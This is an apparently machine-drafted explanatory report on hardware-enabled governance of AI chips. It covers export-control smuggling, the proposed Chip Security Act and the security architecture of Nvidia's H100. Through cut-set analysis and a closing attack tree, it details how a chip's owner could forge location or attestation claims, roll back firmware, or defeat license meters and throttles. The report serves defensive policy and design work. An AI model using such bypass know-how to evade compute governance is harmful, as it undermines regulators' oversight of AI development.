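# Which components an attacker must control to bypass hardware-enabled AI chip governance

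## What does hardware-enabled governance ask of an AI chip, and what counts as bypassing it?

Hardware-enabled governance means using features of AI chips and the machines around them to limit how people use the chips or to prove facts about that use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Variants are already common in consumer products. Apple uses one to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone, and many video games rely on a small security chip, the trusted platform module, to stop players from cheating.

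Interest in doing the same for AI chips comes largely from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader use, in which rival states that sign an agreement on AI development could use the chips to check each other's compliance without revealing the technical secrets that ordinary inspections would expose.

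### The machine under governance

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI workloads. The die at its center is the piece of silicon that computes. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die hold the numbers it is working on, and a sealed package encloses both. The package sits on a circuit board with the parts that supply its power. The board often also holds a memory chip that stores the accelerator's firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device's own small processors.

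A server holds several accelerators. Its host, meaning the main processor with its memory and software, starts the accelerators, loads their programs and sends them data. The server also contains a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an operator monitor, configure and restart the machine even when the host is off. A network card connects the server to others through switches, and faster direct links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect accelerators to each other. The term "interconnect" covers all of these links.

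None of these parts has a complete record of the cluster's activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host has information about its own server's cards and network ports but may have none about the wider layout, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. This is a problem for governance because a large training run, the activity regulators care most about, can spread over more than 100,000 accelerators.

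A governance mechanism can sit in any of these places, and it may not need a new chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that a firmware or driver update could be enough if the hardware already has secure boot or a trusted execution environment. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. A firmware or driver update could reach chips already in use, whereas a redesigned accelerator could take several years to reach production.

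### Four mechanisms

Under offline licensing, an AI chip needs a current license to run at full speed. The license is a signed digital permission for a set amount of computing. The chip reads the license directly, and a meter counts the computing done. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another.

Location verification relies on timing. Landmarks, which are servers in known places, send the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its device key, a secret unique to that chip. The delay limits how far the chip can be from each landmark, because no signal travels faster than light. CNAS stresses that the result can be modest, confirming only that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position.

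Workload attestation covers what the chip has been doing. An attestation is a signed report that lets a remote verifier learn what a device is and what it is running. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish reports by how much they reveal. The simplest give only the amount of computation. That would have been enough for a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Others distinguish AI training from other computing. The most detailed would establish facts about the data or the model, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety evaluation, while keeping the data and model confidential.

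Limits on linking chips target frontier training, which currently requires many accelerators to exchange data at high speed. One design assigns chips to a fixed pod, with fast links inside it and only slow ones to the outside. Another caps how many chips may connect, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap. Both are meant to hinder very large training runs without affecting smaller jobs.

### Lifted limits and forged claims

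Petrie and colleagues separate verification from enforcement. They propose placing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a dedicated "guarantee processor" that checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules. The owner can use this processor to prove claims to outsiders. The same firmware can also block work that breaks a rule, but this enforcement is optional.

An attacker bypasses enforcement by removing a limit, which lets the chip do something it should not, such as compute without a license or join a cluster larger than permitted. Bypassing verification means forging a claim so that the verifier believes something false about the chip, which may be running exactly as it always has.

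Attackers would bypass licensing mainly by lifting limits, and location verification and workload attestation mainly by forging claims. Link limits are open to both kinds of attack, because a regulator may want to cap a cluster's size or only to know it. A forged claim can also lift a limit, as with the chips Petrie and colleagues describe, which would not operate unless they could verify that they were near trusted landmarks.

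An attacker can often forge claims without opening the chip, because much of what the verifier relies on lies outside it. In location verification, the verifier receives a signed answer and infers the chip's distance from the delay. O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to corrupt this inference with the chip intact. An attacker who controls a landmark's clock can falsify the measured delay. One who controls the network path can make a chip look closer than it is, if the verifier assumes ordinary internet routes when converting time to distance and the real route is faster. (A verifier who assumes the speed of light throughout avoids this error but gets a much less precise estimate.) Slowing the answers down achieves less, since a regulator can treat any chip not shown to be in a permitted location as if it were in a forbidden one.

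Workload reports can add up to a false total even if every report is genuine. The developer can leave out some of the accelerators, or spread the work over several data centers so that no verifier adds it up. Either way, the developer needs to control only the software that assigns the work, which is its own.

Limits can also be attacked from outside the chip. Anyone who holds the license provider's signing key can issue permissions that an untouched chip will accept as valid. But the chip must still do the forbidden work, and its designer can at least try to put the meter and the switch that stops the work out of an attacker's reach. A chip designer can't protect a landmark server or a few thousand kilometers of cable in this way.

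A policy can fail without anyone bypassing the hardware controls. For example, a chip in Malaysia can truthfully prove that it is there while a customer in China rents it over the internet. Customers did not have to compromise any component to do this, because the law had not yet dealt with remote use. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the US government moved against the practice on November 16, 2026, with a rule that bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy.

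### The Chip Security Act

These questions have become practical because Congress is close to requiring location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called his answers evasive. A working location mechanism would supply some of the missing information.

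Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act as U.S. Congress' *S. 1705* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require mechanisms that "implement location verification" on covered chips. The House Rules Committee (2025) later posted an amendment, dated August 29, 2025, that allowed a year and required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification.

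The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 5, 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were moving three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill. The three are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the package needed before release, and Faisal expected the text within days. McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass all three by the end of the year.

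Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* report of November 12, lists three ways a company could comply: submit to inspections of its facilities, attest to where its chips are, or use chips that signal their location when they come online. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee website has nearly the same list, but would accept a company's word only if the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. What an attacker has to control depends heavily on the route. Only the location signal depends on a device key and a measured delay. Inspections and company statements depend on people, paperwork and a building, and the smuggler in the Malaysian case used a local data center to fool inspectors.

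People disagree about whether the signal is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," though it never put that in writing. This is only Foster's recollection, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked. His account is consistent with evidence from the Center for AI Safety, which also backs the bill. The center quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop," and says that prototypes already run on H100s.

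Foster is probably right that Nvidia could build it. But the public argument has mostly been about cooperative customers, and a feature that works for them may not work against a smuggler.

Location verification produces a claim, in the sense used above, but does not by itself stop a chip that turns up in the wrong country from computing. The House text and the August amendment both call for location verification. Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced accelerator, which would add a limit for an attacker to remove.

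### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects a machine's user from somebody else, such as a thief or a spy. In hardware-enabled governance, the user may be the adversary, as O'Gara and colleagues emphasize, which changes which protections are useful. The owner has physical access to the machine for as long as an attack takes, and may have thousands of identical machines to practice on. The owner also holds the administrator passwords for the host and the management controller, and controls the power and the network connection. A smuggler who obtains a complete server, as Huang described, gets all of these at once.

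Engineers have some experience securing devices against their owners. The iPhone restricts which apps its buyer can install, and anti-cheat software for video games usually runs on the cheater's own computer. But defeating those protections gets the owner an unapproved app or a won match, while evading a limit on AI training could bring a serious economic or military advantage. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms generally do not anticipate a well-funded attacker with physical access.

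How well-funded, and how worried about getting caught? O'Gara and colleagues borrow three classes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues:

- Minimally adversarial owners spend little on attacks and are very averse to discovery. A cloud company that finds a domestic reporting rule tiresome might belong here.
- Covertly adversarial owners will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. A front company that hopes to keep buying chips is a natural example.
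- Openly adversarial owners will spend very significant resources and don't care who finds out. A state that has walked away from an agreement would qualify.

Reliable detection is much of the defense needed against minimal and covert adversaries, because they fear discovery. Stopping an open adversary requires making the attack impossible, too expensive, or ruinous to the chip. In the basic form of Petrie and colleagues' tamper response, tampering with the enclosure wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign believable claims. This hurts an owner who needs to keep looking compliant, but an openly noncompliant owner loses little unless the accelerator also needs those keys to run. The limited effect on open adversaries is presumably why the design has a harsher option that permanently disables the accelerator.

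The classes of attacker roughly match the two failures. Forged claims are mostly useful to a covert attacker, because they work only while someone is still inclined to believe them, whereas an open attacker wants limits lifted. A location requirement with no limit attached is therefore a reasonable measure against smugglers who need to stay hidden, but a weak one against a government that is willing to let its chips stop reporting.

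### Minimal cut sets

A cut set, a term borrowed from reliability engineering, is a set of components whose control is enough to defeat a mechanism. It is minimal if the attacker needs every component in it. An attacker controls a component if they can make it serve the attack, whether by reading a secret it holds, changing its code, or feeding it false data. Components can include keys, cables and remote servers as well as parts of a chip.

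Suppose an accelerator is meant to stop after a fixed amount of work. A counter measures the work, a checker compares the count with the permitted amount, and a switch stops the chip when the checker signals it to. An attacker who controls the counter can make it undercount. One who controls the checker can block the stop signal, and one who controls the switch can keep the chip running despite the signal. Controlling any one of these components is enough, so there are three minimal cut sets: {counter}, {checker} and {switch}. Controlling the pair {counter, checker} would also work, but the pair is not minimal because either component alone is enough.

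Suppose the designer instead installs three independent limiters, A, B and C, each able to stop the chip by itself. An attacker must control all three to bypass them, so the only minimal cut set is {A, B, C}.

An attacker will look for the cheapest cut set. If control of component *i* costs *c<sub>i</sub>*, the price of defeating the mechanism is the smallest total over all the minimal cut sets *S*:

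cost = min<sub>*S*</sub> Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *S*</sub> *c<sub>i</sub>*

Suppose the three components cost $1 million, $5 million and $20 million to compromise. If compromising any one is enough, the attack costs $1 million, and hardening the $20 million component added no protection. If the attacker must compromise all three, it costs $26 million. The drawback of this redundancy is that a fault in any one limiter can stop an honest customer's chip.

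The sum holds only if the limiters are independent. If they all act through one shared switch, {switch} is a cut set again, no matter how many counters there are. A single signing key that can authorize new firmware for all three limiters is also a cut set, even if it is stored far from the chip.

A mechanism holds as long as the defender keeps at least one component of every minimal cut set out of the attacker's control. In the chain of counter, checker and switch, the defender must protect all three. With three independent limiters, protecting one of them well is enough. An attacker who owns the server already controls some components, including the host software, the management controller and the network cable. If a minimal cut set contains only such components, the owner can defeat the mechanism from the day the server arrives.

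## Where do the keys, rules and enforcement sit in current AI accelerators?

A governance mechanism has to rely on components that the server's owner does not already control, and these are mostly inside the accelerator's package or on the board beneath it. Nvidia's H100 is a useful example because outside researchers have analyzed its security in unusual detail. Nvidia publishes overviews with diagrams that name the processors involved but mostly don't explain what they do.

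Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They studied the H100's confidential computing mode, which turns the accelerator into a trusted execution environment for cloud customers who don't want the company running the server to see their data. The customer works inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the host whose memory the host processor encrypts. The H100 extends this isolation to the work it does for that customer.

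The researchers monitored what went into and out of the chip's internal processors because they couldn't observe the processors directly. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, the software through which a host controls an accelerator, to record what the driver sent to each processor. For the closed parts, they intercepted calls to other software. They also compared the results with three Nvidia patents. This gives a good picture of what enters and leaves the chip, but a less complete one of what happens inside.

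### Start-up, in order

An accelerator should run code only after something already trusted has checked it. Nothing can check the first link in this chain, so every later check relies on the assumption that the first link works. Engineers call this first link, which combines hardware and fixed code, the root of trust.

The H100's chain of trust has up to four links. An Nvidia engineer gave their order in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The first is an external root-of-trust chip, if the board has one. The rest are small processors on the H100 die, in this order: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2.

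According to Gu and colleagues, the external chip is Microchip's CEC1736. The name of an H100 update file in Dell's support article *PowerEdge* is consistent with this. The chip sits on the board, outside the package, and controls the flash memory that stores the accelerator's firmware. At power-on, it checks the FSP's firmware and loads it. It also checks updates to the flash memory and can report on itself and the flash contents without going through the host.

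The FSP's own boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the silicon, checks the FSP's firmware a second time. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* says that the FSP starts as soon as the accelerator has power, independently of the host, and finishes its secure boot before the driver loads.

To run altered FSP firmware on a board with the external chip, an attacker has to defeat both checks, so the cut set is {external chip, FSP boot ROM}. On a board without the external chip, the cut set is {FSP boot ROM}. Both checks probably accept the same Nvidia signature, though, and if they do, anyone who holds the signing key can pass both without tampering with either component.

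The GSP starts next, when the host's driver triggers it. It manages the accelerator's resources and takes commands from the driver for as long as the machine runs. Its firmware comes in two parts. The FSP checks a small first program, which then checks and starts a larger one called the resource manager.

The last component, SEC2, decrypts and verifies commands and data from the host, and wipes memory that a customer has finished with. According to Nvidia's patents, it also switches the accelerator into confidential mode and produces attestation reports. According to the forum thread, the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not see how because the handoff takes place entirely inside the chip, so what checks SEC2's own firmware is undocumented.

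This order is fairly new. In Nvidia's previous generation, Ampere, the boot ROM in SEC2 came first, and a program running on SEC2 loaded the GSP's firmware, according to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation. The important processor can therefore change between generations, and a boundary drawn around it in one generation could leave it out in the next.

### Firmware from an untrusted host

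The GSP's firmware does not live on the accelerator. It comes bundled with the driver, so the owner's own software delivers it at start-up:

1. The driver unpacks the two firmware files and puts them in ordinary, unprotected host memory.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the address of the first file, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies the file and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the program can run.
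4. That program copies the resource manager into the accelerator's memory, checks it and starts the GSP with it.

The host can deliver any file, but the chip will run only a file with a valid signature. Copying the file before checking it also helps stop the host from swapping the contents after the check.

One step in the public account is incomplete. The host supplies both the signature and the public key used to check it. A match between them doesn't prove that the signature is Nvidia's, because an attacker could send their own key and signature. The chip presumably holds something that lets it recognize the right key, such as a fingerprint of Nvidia's key, but the kernel documentation does not describe it.

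An attacker who controls only the host can still withhold the firmware, which makes the accelerator useless to them, or choose among versions that Nvidia has signed. The choice of version matters more, because the signature on old firmware stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which a device rejects firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its secure memory.

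Neither Gu and colleagues nor the kernel documentation describes rollback protection on the H100. Nvidia's *DGX H100 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers an eight-accelerator server, mentions that administrators might downgrade firmware, so the machine probably accepts at least some older versions. If a governance rule were added to existing chips through an update to the GSP's firmware, and the chips still accepted the previous version, the owner could remove the rule by loading the older driver.

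Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver directly. A reply in another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explains that the accelerator signs measurements (hashes that identify exactly what is present) of its fuses, its board firmware and the firmware the driver loads. Cloud customers can tolerate the lack of a direct check because the driver runs inside their own virtual machine, which the host processor can measure. But the owner can rewrite the driver, including any usage rule in it.

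### The device key and the keys below it

The most valuable secret in an H100 is its device key, which Nvidia calls the Device Identity Key. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a different key into each chip's fuses, tiny elements on the die that can change state only once, so the key is permanent. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia accelerator.

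The accelerator signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key but does not sign the reports. An attacker who extracts an attestation key can sign reports as that chip running that firmware. Extracting the device key also lets the attacker certify new attestation keys, but only for that chip.

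Public accounts disagree about which processor signs attestation messages. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia said the FSP handles attestation. According to the patents, SEC2 does, and on that basis Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can reach the device key. The forum engineer says that a partition of the GSP's software signs the messages. Gu and colleagues argue that which processor signs makes no difference to security, since the FSP and SEC2 are both inside the trusted boundary.

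That is right for a customer who has to trust the whole chip anyway, but it is less useful for working out cut sets. The GSP runs a large program that constantly exchanges commands with the host, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types. If GSP software can obtain a signature on whatever it submits, an attacker may need to compromise only that software to forge a report. If SEC2 makes its own measurements and has sole access to the key, the attacker must compromise more than the GSP software.

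The accelerator also uses temporary session keys to protect traffic with the host. The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret at start-up and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the accelerator's memory. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction at each of two software privilege levels.

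Session keys do little for governance. They protect a tenant from a spying server operator, but an adversarial owner can also run the confidential virtual machine, where the driver holds the other copy of every session key. A regulator who needs a secret that the owner doesn't have must rely on the device key and what the chip derives from it.

### Settings outside the package

Gu and colleagues report that an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory chip attached to the accelerator, can store the confidential mode setting, which takes effect at the next reset. The Linux kernel documentation describes what is probably the same memory as the InfoROM. The InfoROM holds persistent values for several settings, including confidential mode and NVLink configuration. Software can read and change such settings by sending requests to the FSP, without a firmware update.

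A customer product needs settings that its owner can change. But if a governance rule, such as a cap on linked accelerators, were stored with them in this memory, an attacker could lift the cap by controlling the memory chip or getting the FSP to accept a change, even with every processor on the die running genuine firmware. The chip could prevent this by authenticating the stored values and checking that they are current. Whether the H100 does this for its existing settings is undocumented.

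Fuses are harder to change, but some can still be programmed after the chip leaves the factory. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* describes a repair that programs additional fuses to permanently turn off a faulty channel of on-package memory. The repair takes place during diagnostics run before a return to the manufacturer, and the accelerator works normally afterwards. However, the repair changes the accelerator's measurements, and drivers earlier than version 550.127.05 do not accept the change as legitimate, so attestation fails.

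So a failed attestation does not prove tampering, and a regulator would need a way to tell a repaired chip from an altered one. The advisory also raises the question of who can authorize the programming of fuses on a chip that has already left the factory, which the public documents do not answer.

### The register scan

Host software controls an accelerator largely by reading and writing its registers, small storage cells that hold settings and status. An administrator can freely access these registers and the accelerator's memory unless confidential mode is on, in which case a hardware firewall blocks most of this access.

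Gu and colleagues tested how much access an H100's confidential mode blocks. Their program acted as a hostile host and read the entire 16-megabyte window that exposes the chip's registers, once with the mode off and once with it on. Each scan took 4,194,304 four-byte reads.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
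| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall clearly works for a cloud customer's purposes, since it cut the number of fields that revealed a value from about 333,000 to 1,042. The zeros also hide the chip's layout, because an outsider can no longer tell a blocked register from an empty address.

The scan shows little about what the remaining 1,042 fields do. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that administrators can manage the accelerator, and these may be harmless, but the company has not published what they do. Gu and colleagues ask it to. The scan also tested only reads, and a register might accept writes even if it returns zero, or reject them even if it returns a value. It did not test other means of access, such as settings requests sent to the FSP or commands from the management controller.

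The "mode off" column matters just as much for governance, because an owner can choose not to use confidential mode, which removes the firewall. The 333,000 readable values may not include any secrets, and the device key is protected without this mode. But if a meter or throttle used ordinary control registers, the designer could not rely on the firewall to protect them. The chip would have to protect those registers in every mode, or refuse to run with the protection off.

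Confidential mode also restricts how data moves inside the accelerator. It sets aside most of the on-package memory as a protected region that the host cannot read. Copy engines encrypt data leaving this region and verify data entering it. Once a computing unit has accessed protected memory, the hardware stops it from accessing anything outside the region. Hardware on the die enforces these rules, but they limit where data may go, not how much computing the owner may do.

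Existing security features can also obstruct a regulator. Petrie and Aarne consider attaching a separate guarantee processor to an existing accelerator and letting it read the on-package memory directly. Nvidia supports such access for other companies' devices, but its current confidential computing blocks it to keep a spying host out. Nvidia would have to add a way for the guarantee processor to read the memory while that protection is on.

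### Attacks the design does not cover

The threat model for H100 confidential computing assumes an attacker who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and attached devices, and who can read and alter traffic between the host and the accelerator. The attacker can also reconfigure the accelerator through the management controller, try to install other firmware, or remove the accelerator from the server. An owner can do much of this from the first day.

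The model leaves out availability. Anyone who controls the host can stop the accelerator from working, and the design includes no protection against this. In a governance setting, an owner gains nothing by switching off their own chip but can gain a great deal by blocking a message. If a regulator revokes permission by sending a stop command, an owner who controls the network cable can block the command and keep the chip running. A license that expires by itself avoids this problem, because the chip eventually stops if it receives no renewal.

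It also leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal connections or memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the dense, layered packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Leaving these attacks out is reasonable when the aim is to protect a tenant's data, since a cloud company would lose more than it gained by wrecking accelerators to read one customer's files. But an owner with thousands of accelerators might be willing to destroy a few dozen to learn how to remove the restrictions on the rest. Data in the on-package memory has to be in readable form for the accelerator to compute on it, so anyone who manages to probe that memory can read a secret or a count stored there.

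Some physical attacks fall between these cases. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who controls a chip's power supply can sometimes make a signature check pass when it should fail, if the chip lacks protection against such interference. The attacker can then run unsigned firmware without opening the package. The H100 has several boot checks, but how well they resist this attack is undocumented.

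The largest mismatch between the H100's security design and governance is in who is trusted. The confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the accelerator, and Gu and colleagues treat it as a critical part of the trusted system. In governance, the adversary may be the person using that virtual machine. Much of the H100's security therefore protects the person governance may need to guard against. The main exceptions are the boot chain and the device key.

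### Blackwell and later chips

Less public information is available about chips newer than the H100. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Blackwell, the next generation, uses the same sequence as the H100, in which the FSP checks the first program and that program loads the resource manager, and SEC2 plays no part. But Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that, from Blackwell onward, SEC2 can also start the GSP by a similar process. They think Nvidia is gradually moving early security functions into SEC2.

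Both accounts could be true if different Blackwell products boot differently. If a single chip supported both routes, a flaw in either would let an attacker load altered GSP firmware, and there would be two cut sets, {FSP check} and {SEC2 check}, instead of one. No public document establishes which is the case.

The external root-of-trust chips are better documented for the whole server. The sample inventory in Nvidia's H100 server guide lists 17 of them. Eight belong to the accelerators and four to the NVLink switches. The other five protect a PCIe switch, a programmable logic chip, two management controllers and the host's start-up firmware. Signal repeaters and power supplies also have firmware in the inventory, but no external root of trust of their own. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* still listed external roots of trust on the accelerator tray in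 March 2026.

Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists external root-of-trust chips for the host's management controller and start-up firmware in servers with the Blackwell B200. An earlier B200 guide includes such chips in updates to the accelerator tray, and its sample inventory shows one for every accelerator. But that inventory repeats the firmware version numbers from the H100 guide, so Nvidia probably copied it, which makes it weak evidence about the B200.

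Nvidia's larger systems keep identity keys in more places. In the switch units of its GB200 racks, a component's identity key may sit in an external root of trust, an internal one or a trusted platform module, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Each external root of trust measures both itself and the component it protects. The BlueField network card also has internal and external roots of trust, according to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*. Verifying a whole rack therefore requires gathering many separate statements, each backed by a different key.

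Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, supports confidential computing across a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 host processors. VentureBeat reports that this includes encrypting the links between accelerators. Neither account explains which processor checks which at start-up.

### Other makers and open designs

Other companies' AI hardware also relies on dedicated security components. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026) compares the H100's generation with Google's TPU v5p, which uses the Titan security chip, and with Microsoft's Cerberus system. Titan and Cerberus began as separate controllers that guard a machine's start-up firmware, much as the CEC1736 does on an H100 board. A company that designs its own root of trust and also operates the machines has both the signing key and physical access. This helps protect the company against outsiders, but gives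 a regulator who doubts the company very little to rely on.

Two projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish root-of-trust designs. OpenTitan is a complete open-source security chip, hosted by the nonprofit lowRISC with Google's backing, and it ships in commercial Chromebooks. Caliptra is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger data-center processor, such as a host processor or an accelerator. It gives the processor an identity, measures firmware at start-up and supports attestation. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced Caliptra in 2022, and it reuses much of OpenTitan's design.

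In an H100, a standalone OpenTitan chip would take roughly the place of the external root of trust, while Caliptra would handle the device key and take the first measurements on the die. Caliptra's position is better for governance because an owner can reach a separate chip on the board more easily than a block inside the accelerator.

Publishing the design mainly helps with trust between the parties. Rival states are unlikely to accept a closed American chip as a neutral source of evidence, so Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to be open to outside audit. They suggest that a chipmaker could confine it to dedicated blocks and publish only those. But an open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to match, and it does not by itself stop a physical attack. An accelerator with Caliptra could still run a closed resource manager signed with a key that only the manufacturer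 holds.

### The component map

These accounts describe no part of the H100 that holds a license, measures computing use for a regulator or restricts where the chip can operate. Its existing rules restrict which firmware may start and which memory and registers the host can access. A designer would have to add a usage limit, and its strength would depend heavily on which of the following places they chose for it.

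| Component | Secret or rule it holds | Who can write to it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External root-of-trust chip, on the board | Control of the firmware flash; check on FSP firmware | Owner can install updates from Nvidia | Its own boot ROM; protection against physical attack undocumented |
| Firmware flash, on the board | FSP firmware and other start-up firmware | Owner, through the update process | External chip, where present; FSP boot ROM for FSP firmware; rollback protection undocumented |
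| FSP, on the die | Rule that only signed GSP firmware may start | ROM: nobody after manufacture. Firmware: Nvidia signs it | External chip and boot ROM; how it recognizes Nvidia's public key undocumented |
| GSP, on the die | Six session keys; control of the accelerator's resources | Host driver supplies firmware that Nvidia has signed | FSP checks the first program, which checks the resource manager |
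| SEC2, on the die | Six session keys; access to the device key, according to the patents | Undocumented | Start-up follows the GSP; exact check undocumented |
| Fuses, on the die | Device key; chip configuration | Nvidia at manufacture; some fuses later, during repair; who authorizes this undocumented | Nvidia's certificate for the device key; signed measurements for configuration |
| Attestation key, on the die | Signature on reports | Nobody directly; the chip derives it at start-up | Certificate signed with the device key; which processor signs reports is disputed |
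| Settings memory, attached to the accelerator | Confidential mode, NVLink configuration and similar choices | Owner, through requests to the FSP | Undocumented |
| Copy engines, on the die | 32 session keys; encryption of data leaving protected memory | Driver negotiates the keys; other controls undocumented | Authentication of each encrypted transfer |
| Register firewall, on the die | Rule that blocks most host access | Owner chooses the mode; finer controls undocumented | Purpose of 1,042 readable fields undocumented |
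| On-package memory | Data and programs in readable form | Accelerator's own units; also the host when confidential mode is off | Protected region in confidential mode; no defense claimed against probing |
| Host driver | Master secret and the host's copy of all 44 session keys | Owner, or the tenant in a cloud | Nothing on the accelerator checks it directly |

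## What must an attacker control to lift a usage limit?

No part of an H100 measures computing for a regulator, so a usage limit would require new hardware or new firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out a firmware version step by step. The idea came from two earlier reports, one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND and one from CNAS (2024). CNAS considered export control enforcement an especially promising early use.

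Kulp and colleagues divided the mechanism into a license, a meter and a throttle that slows or stops an unlicensed chip. Petrie looked for the simplest version that a chipmaker could send to chips already in use.

### One license, from issue to expiry

Petrie's license is a small file that contains the chip's number, the license's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second would use up in just under six days. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The owner can deliver it by any route, because altering the file makes the signature invalid.

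After secure boot, the accelerator handles the license in this order:

1. It looks for an unused license in its permanent memory. If it finds none that passes the next three checks, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
2. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
3. It compares the device number in the license with its own.
4. It checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example).
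5. It records the license number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and adds the allowance to its balance.
6. As it works, a meter subtracts cycles from the balance.
7. When the balance reaches zero, it halts and returns to the first step.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the RAND version, in which an unlicensed accelerator drops to 1% of its performance instead of halting. This does less harm to an honest owner whose renewal is late, but it also gives a smuggler with 100,000 unlicensed accelerators as much computing power as 1,000 licensed ones.

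### The attack tree

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. The goal here is to run the accelerator beyond its allowance. Each entry below names a component and what an attacker gains by controlling it.

- Avoid the license rule
  - Start-up signature check: the chip runs firmware that lacks the rule.
  - Stored minimum version: the chip accepts genuine firmware from before the rule existed.
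- Add allowance that the regulator did not issue
  - Stored public key: the chip accepts licenses that the attacker has signed.
  - License signature check: the chip accepts a license with no valid signature.
  - Device number: many chips can use one chip's license.
  - Record of used licenses: one chip can use the same license repeatedly.
- Keep the balance from falling
  - Meter: the chip undercounts its work.
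  - Clock signal that the meter counts: the meter works correctly but receives too few ticks.
- Keep computing at zero
  - Comparison of balance and usage: nothing triggers the throttle.
  - Throttle: the trigger has no effect.

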